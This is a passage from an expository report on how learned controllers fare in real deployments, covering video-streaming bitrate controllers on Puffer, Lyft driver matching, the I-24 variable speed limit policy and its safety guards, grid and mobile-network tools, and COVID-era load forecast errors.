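The experiment compared five controllers. One was the buffer rule. Two used model predictive control (MPC), which forecasts the connection speed and plans several chunks ahead, with one being a more cautious version of the other. The fourth was Pensieve, the RL controller that did badly on unfamiliar connections in simulation, and the fifth was Fugu, the researchers' own design.

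| Controller | Time frozen | Picture quality | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 33.6 min |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 30.8 min |
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 31.6 min |
| Cautious MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 31.0 min |

(Picture quality measures how closely the compressed picture matches the original. Higher is better.)

Pensieve had beaten the buffer rule in its developers' tests. On Puffer, its picture quality was worse than the buffer rule's, and it froze slightly less, but the difference in freezing was within the margin of error. That margin was 13% to 21% of each controller's figure, even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller. Only 4% of streams froze, and connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the freezing. Yan and colleagues calculate that reliably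 distinguishing two controllers that differ by 15% takes about two years of video. Earlier studies had reported improvements of roughly this size, some from experiments that lasted only hours or days.

Fugu uses machine learning only to predict how long each available version of the next five chunks would take to arrive. A neural network makes these predictions from recent downloads and the server's measurements of the connection, and a conventional planner then uses them to choose the bitrates. The network learns from Puffer's own records, which include the actual time for each download as soon as it finishes.

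Video streamed with Fugu froze for 32% less time than video streamed with the buffer rule, a difference of about two seconds per hour. Fugu's network gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time. When the researchers replaced these probabilities with a single best guess, freezing became five times as common.

### How much of the failure came from the training data

Few field trials include the second controller needed to measure shift loss, but Puffer had two such comparisons.

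Yan and colleagues trained another copy of Fugu in an emulator that replayed recorded American broadband speeds. On Puffer, this copy did far worse than the Fugu trained on live data, and worse than every other controller in the comparison. Since the two copies had the same design, distribution shift accounts for nearly all of the gap. This is strong evidence that a design that performs best in a trial when trained on live data can perform worst when trained in an emulator.

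The researchers retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded on Puffer and tested it in January 2020, in a comparison that covered 244,028 streams. It improved but was still significantly worse than the buffer rule, so unfamiliar connection speeds explain only part of its failure.

The sim-to-real gap may still explain some of the rest. Pensieve's simulator replays a recorded speed whatever the controller requests, while the speed of a real connection depends partly on the size of the chunk. Pensieve also had two disadvantages unrelated to the simulator's realism. It was trained to maximise bitrate, whereas the trial scored picture quality, and it didn't receive the quality scores of upcoming chunks that the other controllers used. The mismatch in objectives counts as distribution shift under the broad definition, but the missing information would have been a disadvantage under any conditions.

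To test whether Fugu's training became outdated, the researchers also compared a version retrained every day with versions last trained between February and May 2019. Across 490,596 streams, they found no benefit from daily retraining, even over versions up to 11 months old, and called the practice "overkill".

### A lead that did not hold in other countries

RL has since done much better on Puffer. UC Irvine's *A New Framework for Improved Video Streaming* (2025) describes Gelato, an RL controller by Sagar Patel and colleagues. They blame many of the earlier failures on skewed training data. Most recorded connections are fast, so a controller trains little on the slow ones, where its choices matter most. *Plume* (2023) describes their training method, which groups similar recordings and trains on each group equally often. If 90% of recordings are fast and 10% are slow, each kind makes up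 half of the training.

Gelato was trained in a simulator on about 40,000 recordings that Puffer made in April and May 2021. In live service from October 2022 to October 2023, its video froze 78% less than Fugu's and 81% less than the buffer rule's, and the picture was slightly sharper. Together, the controllers in this comparison streamed 58.9 years of video. So an RL controller trained in a simulator can outperform other controllers on a real network, even when its training data is more than a year old.

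The rebalancing accounted for only part of Gelato's advantage. Video froze 75% less under Gelato than under a tuned conventional rule, and still froze 45% less without the rebalancing, which made almost no difference to the gain in picture quality. Gelato's design also removed both of Pensieve's handicaps, because its reward measures picture quality and it receives the size and quality of the next five video chunks.

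*Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) then tested the same controllers elsewhere, using servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and 11,156 paid viewers in 93 countries. Video froze 3.8 times as much with rebalanced Gelato as with Fugu, and 3.6 times as much with Gelato without rebalancing. The buffer rule matched Fugu on freezing but had worse picture quality. The controller that froze least on Puffer had therefore lost its advantage over a rule that involves no learning. In *Plume*'s simulations, the same training method had done well when most training connections were fast and most test connections were slow, so the simulations did not predict this loss.

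Hoffman and colleagues think Puffer's audience is unrepresentative. It is entirely American, and people with poor connections may have stopped using the site. As evidence, they point out that video streamed with the February 2019 version of Fugu, which had not been retrained, froze about half as much in February 2025 as it had six years earlier. Faster home connections could also explain the drop.

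Fugu's robustness has been credited to its combination of a learned forecast and a conventional planner. This is plausible, but Fugu and Gelato were also trained on different data. Fugu's data came from early 2019 and Gelato's from 2021, when viewers with poor connections had had two more years to leave the service.

The study is also small, with 510 hours of video in total and only 20 in Mumbai. The average session lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds. A two-second freeze is 1.2% of a session that short, but only 0.1% of a half-hour visit to Puffer. Short sessions raise the percentage of time frozen for every controller, so they can't explain the change in ranking unless Gelato is especially weak at the start of a stream. Nobody trained a version of Gelato on connections like those in São Paulo, so its shift loss there is unknown, but the buffer rule's results show that much of the freezing was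 avoidable.

### Matching drivers and riders

Every few seconds, Lyft's system collects the waiting requests and the available drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and has an optimisation program find the matches with the highest total weight. Learning affects only the weights. The system estimates V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. Apart from adjustments for trip length and possible cancellation, the weight of a trip is

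fare + V(destination) − V(current location).

Suppose a driver's current location is worth $100. A $20 trip to a suburb worth $70 has a weight of −10, while a $12 trip to a downtown area worth $105 has a weight of 17. The program ranks the cheaper trip higher because it leaves the driver in a more valuable area.

The system also learns from these trips. After each match, it moves V(current location) a small step towards the fare plus the discounted value of the destination, and it lowers the value of places where drivers sit idle. The estimates can therefore follow changes in demand as they happen. When drivers were scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, values there rose above the previous week's and later came back down.

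Lyft ran its switchback experiments in most of its markets in 2021. According to Azagirre and colleagues, the share of requests with no available driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere that year. Azagirre and colleagues give no margins of error for these results, and nearly all of them are current or former Lyft employees.

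Although the system learned from live data, an early version recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases because its design ignored some complications of the business. The team estimated V with a simple weighted sum because they considered neural networks too opaque for such a critical system.

Ride-hailing systems deployed earlier, including the one at China's DiDi, learned from large sets of past trips. Azagirre and colleagues explain that such a system keeps its estimates fixed for an extended time, such as a week, between rounds of training. It would presumably have reacted late to New Year's Eve in Miami. But Lyft compared its new system with its own earlier matching, not with a learned system retrained weekly, so the trial doesn't show how much the continuous updates contributed.

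### Ordering stock

A retailer can randomise by product, because ordering more kettles hardly affects umbrella sales. Close substitutes still interfere with each other, however. If the learned policy keeps one umbrella in stock while an untreated one runs out, some customers will switch, and sales that the retailer would have made anyway will be counted as gains from the policy. Products may also compete for warehouse space.

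Amazon's *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) trained a buying policy by replaying historical records, and reported better results than conventional ordering rules in simulation and in live use. At the Chinese retailer JD.com, Qi and colleagues tested a neural network that computes order quantities from the data without a separate demand forecast, having been trained on the orders that would have been best in hindsight. In their field experiment, it lowered the costs of holding stock and of running out, compared with the company's existing practice.

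Later work has added more inventory theory to the learned policies. Maggiar and colleagues build known properties of the best possible policy into the neural network, and Alibaba builds in the base-stock rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the rule reduced the number of attempts with different settings that two standard RL methods needed to beat a policy trained by a third method, from 17 to 11 for one and from 32 to 7 for the other. Needing fewer attempts could also help after a distribution shift, since retraining may mean searching for good settings again.

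### A hundred cars on a Nashville freeway

In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. A car that keeps a steadier speed can weaken the wave. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained to do this by replaying recorded trips from Interstate 24 in a one-lane simulator. When the policy controlled 4% of cars in simulation, fuel use fell by more than 15% on trips with many waves.

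In November 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars on the same freeway for five morning rush hours. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), they trained more than 150 drivers and tested both learned controllers and controllers based on mathematical models. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers.

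The test showed that a policy trained on replayed traffic can operate on real cars in a real rush hour. Its effect on fuel use is much harder to measure. Randomising individual cars wouldn't work, because much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind them. Comparing whole mornings avoids this problem but leaves very little data. Suppose fuel use per mile varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 10%. A comparison of three mornings with a controller and two without then has a standard error of about 9%, so more often than not it would fail to detect a true saving of 15%, the figure from the simulator.

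*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (2025) describes a later evaluation of another learned controller, which sets the speed limits on this freeway. The evaluation used the cameras that had recorded the test.

### Traffic signals, and a pilot that should not count

An "AI" signal controller has run the busiest intersection in Marin County, California, since August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), it reduced the time people spend in traffic there by about 30%. The system tracks vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, simulates their next movements up to ten times a second, and selects the best of the permitted signal plans.

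This description doesn't include a learned policy. The controller seems closer to the grid rules that simulate each action before choosing one, and any machine learning is probably used to recognize road users. The pilot is therefore not evidence that learned signal controllers can cope with distribution shift. It also covered only one intersection, and the reported saving of 91 hours has no stated period or margin of error.

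Field tests of conventional controllers have some of the same difficulties as tests of learned ones. Wang, Severino and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, ran model predictive control at four intersections in Chattanooga, Tennessee, for two hours around noon on four days in June 2021. Where the detectors gave poor data and no other live source was available, they fed the controller constant values based on past congestion. Traffic was still changing after the pandemic, so they could compare the results only with the weeks just before and after. Researchers and city engineers monitored the intersections by camera throughout.

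The Traffic-R1 trial in China alternated weekly, which made it closer to a switchback test of a learned controller, although human experts approved the ordinary signal plans.

### What the successful controllers had in common

| Controller | Training data | Time until the result is known | Cost of one bad decision | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Live records | Seconds | A frozen picture | Daily, with no measured benefit |
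| Gelato | Simulator that replays live records | Seconds | A frozen picture | Won with data over a year old |
| Lyft matching | Live operation | Minutes to hours | A long wait or a lost fare | Continuous |
| DiDi matching | Past trips | Minutes to hours | A long wait or a lost fare | Periodic, for example weekly |

All four controllers learned from records of the service they would run, and none relied on an invented model of its users. The stock-ordering policies at Amazon and JD.com also learned from company records, although the effects of a poor order can take weeks to appear.

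Replaying recorded data suits stock control better than traffic signals, because signal timings change the queues. It also suits a car on a freeway, which has little effect on the traffic ahead, and to a lesser extent video streaming. This may explain why the successes are in streaming, ride-hailing and stock control. Designers of signal controllers have to simulate how traffic responds. Lyft avoided this problem by learning from live operation, which is acceptable when a mistake only means a longer wait.

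The conditions covered by a controller's training data seem to matter more than how recently it was trained. Fugu gained nothing measurable from daily retraining, and Gelato performed best on Puffer with old training data but did badly with viewers in other countries. Lyft's controller might be an exception, because the value of having a driver in a given place changes by the hour.

Quick feedback and low-stakes mistakes don't guarantee success. Facebook had both advantages when it tested a controller similar to Pensieve on 30 million streams, but according to Yan and colleagues, any change in video freezing was within statistical noise. Companies may be less willing to publish failures than successes, so other controllers with the same advantages may have failed unnoticed.

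### Rare events in short trials

If a failure never occurs in n independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Each controller in the main Puffer experiment ran about 127,000 streams. A failure that never appeared in them could still affect as many as about one stream in 42,000, which a video service can probably accept.

A signal controller that runs for 15 evenings without gridlock could still cause it on up to 18% of evenings. Adding intersections helps less than it seems to, because a snowstorm affects all of them at once and so counts as roughly one observation. For a power grid, even one blackout in several thousand days might be too many, and ruling out that rate by observation alone would take decades.

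Close supervision makes trials safer but less informative about the worst cases. If engineers take over whenever a queue looks dangerous, they never learn how bad it would have become without intervention.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a year of good results doesn't rule out a sudden failure, for example when a viewer joins from an unfamiliar kind of network. A year-long trial has only about a 10% chance of including an event that happens once a decade. In a switchback trial, only one of the two controllers will be running during the event if it is short.

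## Learned controllers in routine operation

A trial lasts weeks or months, but a controller in routine operation has to cope with whatever happens on the network for years. The best-documented example on a road is a learned policy that began setting speed limits in March 2024 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the freeway used in the hundred-car experiment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained the policy in a simulator and deployed it on the road in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*.

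The signs hang from 67 gantries about half a mile apart, 34 westbound, towards Nashville, and 33 eastbound. More than 160,000 vehicles use the road on an average day. A driver travelling at 70 mph who meets a stationary queue may not stop in time, so the signs are mainly meant to slow traffic in steps before it reaches the queue.

### One small policy on 67 signs

For each sign, the policy receives the speed of nearby traffic and the occupancy, which is roughly the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor. It also receives the same two measurements for the next sign upstream and the limit chosen for the next sign downstream. Every 30 seconds, it uses these five numbers to choose a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The software works through the signs in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each choice can take account of the one ahead of it.

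Training used a simulated seven-mile stretch of road with eight speed-limit signs upstream of a busy on-ramp. Traffic on the main road was heavy for an hour and then fell by half, so a queue formed and then cleared. Only 5% of the simulated drivers deliberately obeyed the signs, though each of them also slowed the cars behind. The reward function penalized high speed limits in congested traffic and gave bonuses for a gradual slowdown before the queue and for high limits when the road was clear.

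All eight signs shared one policy that needed only local measurements, so the researchers could copy it to any number of signs. Before using it in real traffic, they tested it in a simulation of the whole westbound road, with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and different rates of compliance.

The project used a simulator partly because real data were not yet available. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), the plan was to develop the software with data from the new roadside equipment, but supply problems delayed construction until June 2023. The department now recommends waiting for real data before developing such a model. It also describes the system as learning from real-world data today, but neither research paper on the deployment mentions retraining the policy.

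From January to March 2024 the policy ran on live sensor data without controlling the signs, and the researchers adjusted the rules around it until they were satisfied with its behaviour. New versions of the software still go through about a month of such testing. There had been 16 releases by December 2024.

### A mask and three guards

Federal rules allow the speed limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach slower traffic. A mask enforces this by removing any speed that would break the rule before the policy chooses. If a sign shows 30 mph, the sign before it can show at most 40, and the one before that at most 50. Drivers approaching a queue might therefore pass signs showing 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30. The mask doesn't restrict increases, so a sign beyond the queue can go straight back to 70.

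Three safety guards then check the result:

- The speed-matching guard keeps limits close to the actual speed of traffic. If the policy picks 30 where traffic is moving at 44 mph, the guard rounds the measured speed up to 50, but posts only 40 if the next sign downstream shows 30. If the policy picks 70 on a crowded stretch where traffic is moving at 52, the guard posts 60.
- The maximum-speed guard applies the local legal limit, which is 55 or 65 mph at some signs, or a temporary limit that operators have set for roadworks.
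- The debounce guard removes a single high limit between two lower ones. In the row 30, 60, 50, the version of 2024 changed the middle sign to 30, the lower of its neighbours. A later version changes it to 50.

The traffic management centre's software checks the limits again and posts them without human approval. The same system only recommends changes to signal timings on nearby streets, and it relies on staff to enter lane closure data.

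The speed-matching guard also limits what the policy can achieve. A low limit well upstream of a jam can in principle hold traffic back until the jam clears, but the state wants limits that it can easily explain to drivers. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) calculates that ideal speed limits on a 5.6 km stretch of this corridor could have removed 58.5% of the delay over eight congested days, and between 17% and 89% on individual days. These figures are for a modelled optimum, and nobody has measured how much of that reduction the guard prevents.

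### How often the guards stepped in

The system made 34 million decisions between 8 March and 8 September 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, a later paper by the same team, gives the share in which the policy's choice reached the sign unchanged, and the share that each guard corrected:

| | Westbound, all day | Westbound, peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
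| Policy's choice stood, all signs | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Policy's choice stood, signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |
| Speed-matching guard, same signs | 1.3% | 5.2% | 2.1% | 11.7% |
| Debounce guard, same signs | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Over the whole day, most corrections were trivial. Ten signs have a legal maximum below 70 mph, which the training scenario did not include, so the policy outputs 70 mph there whenever the road is clear, and the guard reduces it. Excluding these signs is reasonable and gives the 98% figure that the researchers quote most often.

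But that figure includes every quiet night, when 70 is nearly always correct. During the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven, even at signs with the normal maximum. In the table, a choice also counts as the policy's own if the mask had already removed the option it would otherwise have chosen, and there is no published figure for how often that happened.

The 98% measures how often the policy's choices were allowed, although Gigax presents it as "effectiveness" in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a statement marking the first year of operation. A sign that keeps showing 70 for two minutes while a queue forms may break none of the rules, and it would count as a success. Some of the corrections in the eastbound peak may also reflect strict rules more than poor choices.

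### How far the road was from the simulator

Zhang and colleagues are among the few operators of learned controllers to have published a measurement of their own sim-to-real gap. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak on each of ten real days, and calculated the Wasserstein distance between every pair of these 20 samples. The simulated samples were very similar to one another, the real ones varied more, and the distances between the two groups were larger than those within either.

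The researchers conclude that the policy is robust to this mismatch because the guards seldom had to intervene. Rare interventions don't establish this, since a choice the guards allow can still be a poor one. Nobody has published a comparison with a policy trained on real traffic, so it is unknown how much performance is lost to the shift. It is also unknown how much conditions on the road differ from the original eight-sign training scenario, because the simulated samples came from the 34-sign test environment.

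The distance covers only what the policy observes, so it doesn't show whether real drivers respond to a lower limit as simulated ones do. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) estimated how often traffic kept roughly to the posted limit. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, and drivers heading into Nashville in the morning complied less than those going home in the afternoon. These rates aren't comparable with the 5% in the simulator, since a car stuck in a queue counts as complying whether or not its driver looked at the sign. But the variation across lanes and commutes suggests that a single fixed rate is a crude model of compliance.

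### Better warnings than the earlier rules

Before March 2024, a rule-based algorithm set the speed limits to follow the measured speed of traffic. The researchers compared it with the learned policy on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using seven westbound signs on a stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. The old algorithm received the same radar data as the policy but did not control the signs. If a vehicle slowed below 30 mph before the next sign, the last sign it passed should have shown 30.

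| Controller and its data | Slowdowns with a correct warning | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned, radar | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned, camera speeds averaged over all lanes | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned, camera speeds for each lane | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The learned policy missed 11.4% of slowdowns, compared with 25.6% for the old rules, with no increase in false warnings. It also reacted faster to unexpected jams, such as those after a crash. Across several hundred of these between January and June 2024, it lowered the speed limit less than a minute after the jam began, on average, while the old rules took just over two minutes. The traffic management centre's own reports came more than nine minutes after the start. Some of its staff now treat an unusual speed limit as an alarm and turn the nearest camera towards that stretch of road.

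The third row of the table shows the same policy as the second row but with better data, and the missed warnings fall from 11.4% to 6%. Nearly half of the misses were therefore due to the radar readings, which the system averages over 90 seconds and across all lanes. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* suggests estimating finer detail from the radar data, much like the remedies that reconstruct the readings of faulty detectors.

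The cameras also showed that checking the policy against the radar data it acted on overstated its accuracy. By that measure, the policy gave correct warnings 98.0% of the time. The true figure was almost ten points lower, which an agency without cameras would have had no way to discover.

This is one of the fairest comparisons between a learned and a conventional controller on any network, because it tests both on the same traffic at the same moment. However, it covers only seven signs, on summer mornings, and the traffic had already responded to the speed limits set by the learned policy. The old algorithm is also not the strongest possible baseline. SPECIALIST, a conventional algorithm based on the theory of how traffic waves move, cleared nearly 80% of the waves for which it was activated on the A12 in the Netherlands, but nobody has tried it on Interstate 24.

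### The 26% fall in crashes

The best-known claim about the system is that it reduced the crash rate by 26%. The figure comes from a comparison of the year before the signs went live, in June 2023, with the year after. These are the monthly averages:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes while the signs showed a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Crashes at other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
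| All crashes | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

(For the year before, the researchers ran the algorithm on old radar records to work out when it would have reduced the limit.)

The 26% appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. This is partly reasonable, because signs showing the normal limit can't prevent crashes, so crashes at those times reflect the general trend in road safety, and crashes also increased on two other Nashville freeways. But the total number of crashes on Interstate 24 hardly changed. The learned policy was in use for only the last three and a half months of the second year, so most of the evidence concerns the rules it replaced.

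Official summaries now use the smaller number. The title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes "a 14 Percent Reduction in Crashes" to the system but omits the condition that the signs were showing a reduced limit.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation comes closer to isolating the learned policy, by splitting the results into phases. It compares each phase with the average for the same months in two earlier years:

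| Phase | All crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, before the decision software (June–September 2023) | 448 → 369 (−18%) | 198 → 164 (−17%) | 6 → 4 |
| Rule-based software (September 2023–February 2024) | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 359 → 359 (0%) | 14 → 17 |
| Learned policy (March–December 2024) | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) | 662 → 510 (−23%) | 27 → 30 |

The learned policy looks much better than the rules here. But the largest fall in total crashes came in the first phase, before either version of the software was in control, so something else can evidently cause changes this large. The phases also cover different seasons, and this part of the evaluation has no comparison road.

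The department adds that the cost of crashes rose by 14%, or $32 million, in the learned phase, and attributes this mainly to serious injuries. That explanation can't be right by the department's own prices, because three more serious-injury crashes would add about $4 million and one fewer fatal crash would save $13 million.

Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Over about five months, the traffic management centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected, and the police-based database contained 45%. The centre has logged a larger share of events since the new system arrived, so its records would show an increase even if the real number of crashes had not changed. The 26% figure comes from those records, so this particular bias makes the system look worse.

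Gu and Han offer the best-controlled estimate. They used crashes on three other stretches of freeway around Nashville to predict what would have happened on Interstate 24 without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% below the prediction, and crashes with only property damage were 3.8% below it. The evaluation also reports an 18.1% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but its table lists 34 against a predicted 29, which would be an increase. The 34 may be a misprint, since a count of 24 would fit the stated reduction. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, fell 18% in two years, from 213 to 174. The one-year comparison had shown a 50% fall.

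Together, these results make it likely that the signs prevent some rear-end crashes. The results cover the lane-closure signs and both algorithms, so they can't show what learning contributed. Variable limits have had similar effects elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian evaluation in which rear-end collisions fell by 20%, years before a learned policy first controlled such signs. In Virginia, the rate of rear-end crashes fell by 9% and the rate of fatal and injury crashes fell by 22%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026).

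### Longer delays, and an argument about value

In the learned phase, the average westbound trip took 23.5 minutes, compared with 21.9 in the same months of earlier years. Gu and Han found that typical peak-hour delay per mile rose by 9.8% eastbound and 41.4% westbound after the signs went live. Lower limits may have contributed, but traffic also grew, and the westbound peak had already been getting worse. The average peak trip took 26.1 minutes two years before the signs, 29.7 the year before, 32.5 in the first year with them and 31.4 in the second. There is no comparison road for delay, so the signs may have increased or reduced it.

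Because the effects are so uncertain, estimates of the project's value differ widely. The state estimates $4.98 of benefit for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13, using a shorter period and a higher discount rate. The state's estimate includes roughly $30 million in annual crash savings, of which $13.2 million comes from avoiding a single fatal crash a year. Gu and Han left out fatal crashes because there were too few to support a conclusion.

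The decision software cost $5.8 million of the $74.5 million total. Most of the rest paid for signs, sensors and other equipment that a rule-based controller would also have needed.

### Power grids, where the software mostly advises

Power companies have been more cautious about letting learned software act. The closest counterpart to Interstate 24 is a prototype in the control centre of the provincial grid company in Jiangsu, China, described in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020). Every five minutes the prototype exchanges data with the centre's energy management system, and in less than a second a learned policy produces settings meant to keep voltages in range and reduce power losses without overloading any line. The policy is trained offline and also updated periodically online, which should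 help it follow changes in the grid.

The published tests start from snapshots of the real grid, but a model of the grid calculates the effect of each action. If the model is wrong about a transformer, the test will contain the same error as the training. The results are therefore good evidence that the policy can handle the situations that arise in Jiangsu, but much weaker evidence of how the real grid would respond to its actions. The tests also do not cover long unsupervised operation, as the Nashville record does.

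TenneT and RTE, the Dutch and French grid operators whose researchers produced several of the simulation studies described earlier, have concentrated on systems that advise staff. TenneT's GridOptions tool looks for switching actions that would relieve congestion expected the next day and suggests them to the engineers who plan the grid's operation. It relies mainly on an optimisation search, so it has no trained policy that could become outdated, although it still depends on forecasts and a grid model. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), from RTE, sets out a design for an assistant that would alert operators to problems and help them find solutions, while leaving the decisions to them.

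When a learned controller only gives advice, a person guards against its mistakes by reviewing its suggestions. This is practical when operators have minutes or hours to check a suggestion in a simulator, but impossible for 67 signs that change every 30 seconds. Human review also makes distribution shift harder to detect from results alone. Suppose a tool's share of bad suggestions rises from 1% to 5% after the grid changes, and operators catch nine out of ten of them. Bad actions on the grid rise only from 0.1% to 0.5%, which could go unnoticed for a long time. The share of suggestions that operators reject would reveal the change much sooner, provided someone records it. In Nashville, the state's evidence that staff rarely altered or ignored the system's recommendations comes from interviews with four people.

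### Tuning mobile networks

Adjusting mobile antennas seems well suited to learned control, because operators have thousands of them and a poor setting usually means slow data or dropped calls in one neighbourhood. But operators have worried about even temporary losses of service. In *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020) write that the prospect of degraded performance had kept reinforcement learning from being used to set antenna angles in real networks. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with other cells, but it can leave distant users without coverage.

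Their solution was to train the new policy only on the existing controller's records. The new policy copies the old one except where the records contain enough examples of an alternative. This protects against unfamiliar situations, but not against a change in the network that makes the records misleading. The results suggest that the method could work in real networks, but the experiments were not a deployment.

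*Auric* (Mahimkar, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that did reach production, though its task is more modest. It recommends settings when an operator adds a new carrier, which is a block of radio spectrum in use at a base station, based on the settings of similar carriers, particularly nearby ones. In tests on data from a real network, its accuracy was 96%. This was measured against settings that engineers had already chosen, so a recommendation could count as correct even if it no longer suited the traffic. The system chooses a starting configuration and doesn't keep adjusting it as traffic changes, so a mistake can't feed back into its next decision as it can on a freeway.

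## What sudden real changes in demand did to models in service

In spring 2020, lockdowns changed demand on many networks within days. Because the cause was unrelated to the models forecasting demand, the lockdowns are a natural experiment in how models in service perform after a large, abrupt shift. The best records come from power grids, whose operators forecast the next day's demand to decide which power stations should run. They publish these forecasts and, later, the actual demand.

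Both the level and the daily pattern of demand changed. At PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, daily peaks were 8–10% lower than expected for much of April and 12–14% lower in early May (Bryson 2020, *Testimony of Mike Bryson, Senior Vice President*). The morning peak, usually between 7 and 8 a.m., came as much as two hours later.

### Forecast errors at grid operators

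Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations*, compared the average errors of day-ahead forecasts at seven American operators in 2019 and 2020. Each cell gives the percentage error for 2019, then for 2020. The July figures cover only the first half of the month.

| Operator | March | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
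| California (CAISO) | 2.7 → 3.4 | 2.8 → 3.9 | 2.7 → 6.0 | 4.1 → 4.3 | 3.1 → 3.9 |
| Midwest (MISO) | 1.6 → 2.9 | 1.3 → 3.0 | 1.3 → 1.7 | 1.8 → 2.4 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| New England (ISO-NE) | 2.3 → 2.5 | 2.5 → 2.7 | 2.4 → 3.1 | 2.4 → 2.5 | 3.1 → 2.1 |
| New York (NYISO) | 2.8 → 2.3 | 3.1 → 2.7 | 3.2 → 2.0 | 3.1 → 2.4 | 2.8 → 2.0 |
| PJM | 1.9 → 2.9 | 2.3 → 2.8 | 1.7 → 2.4 | 2.0 → 2.7 | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Central states (SPP) | 4.0 → 4.9 | 3.8 → 4.5 | 3.1 → 3.9 | 3.0 → 3.1 | 3.0 → 4.2 |
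| Texas (ERCOT) | 2.7 → 1.8 | 2.2 → 2.3 | 2.3 → 2.9 | 3.0 → 2.5 | 2.1 → 1.4 |

In April, six of the seven had larger errors than a year earlier, but by July four had smaller ones. Ruan and colleagues call the overall impact "rather limited". New York's errors were smaller than in 2019 in every month. However, *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found larger errors there in the four weeks after the stay-at-home order than in the same weeks of 2019. Whether New York's errors grew therefore seems to depend on which weeks and which measure of error researchers compare.

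Staff were correcting the software, so these figures don't show how well it performed on its own. ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) explains that forecasters adjust the forecast when conditions differ from what they expected. PJM's dispatchers had already made refinements in March that greatly improved accuracy, according to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*.

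Models that nobody corrected did worse. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) describes three neural networks trained on New York data from before the stay-at-home order. Their average errors over the next ten weeks were between 4.5% and 5.3%, with peaks above 10% on some days. The operator's forecasts were off by 2.0% to 2.7% in April and May. Some of this gap may have existed before the lockdown.

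Kazmi and Tao's *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts* found that most of the 16 European countries it studied had their forecast errors under control again within days to weeks. Spain was the exception. Its forecasts, normally among the most accurate with an error of 1.1%, had one of the largest increases in error, so accuracy in ordinary times was a poor guide to robustness. For Italy, *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) puts the operator's average error during the pandemic at roughly four times its normal level, whereas Kazmi and Tao found no sustained rise. European operators don't publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the recovery came from software and how much from staff.

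### How a French model followed the change

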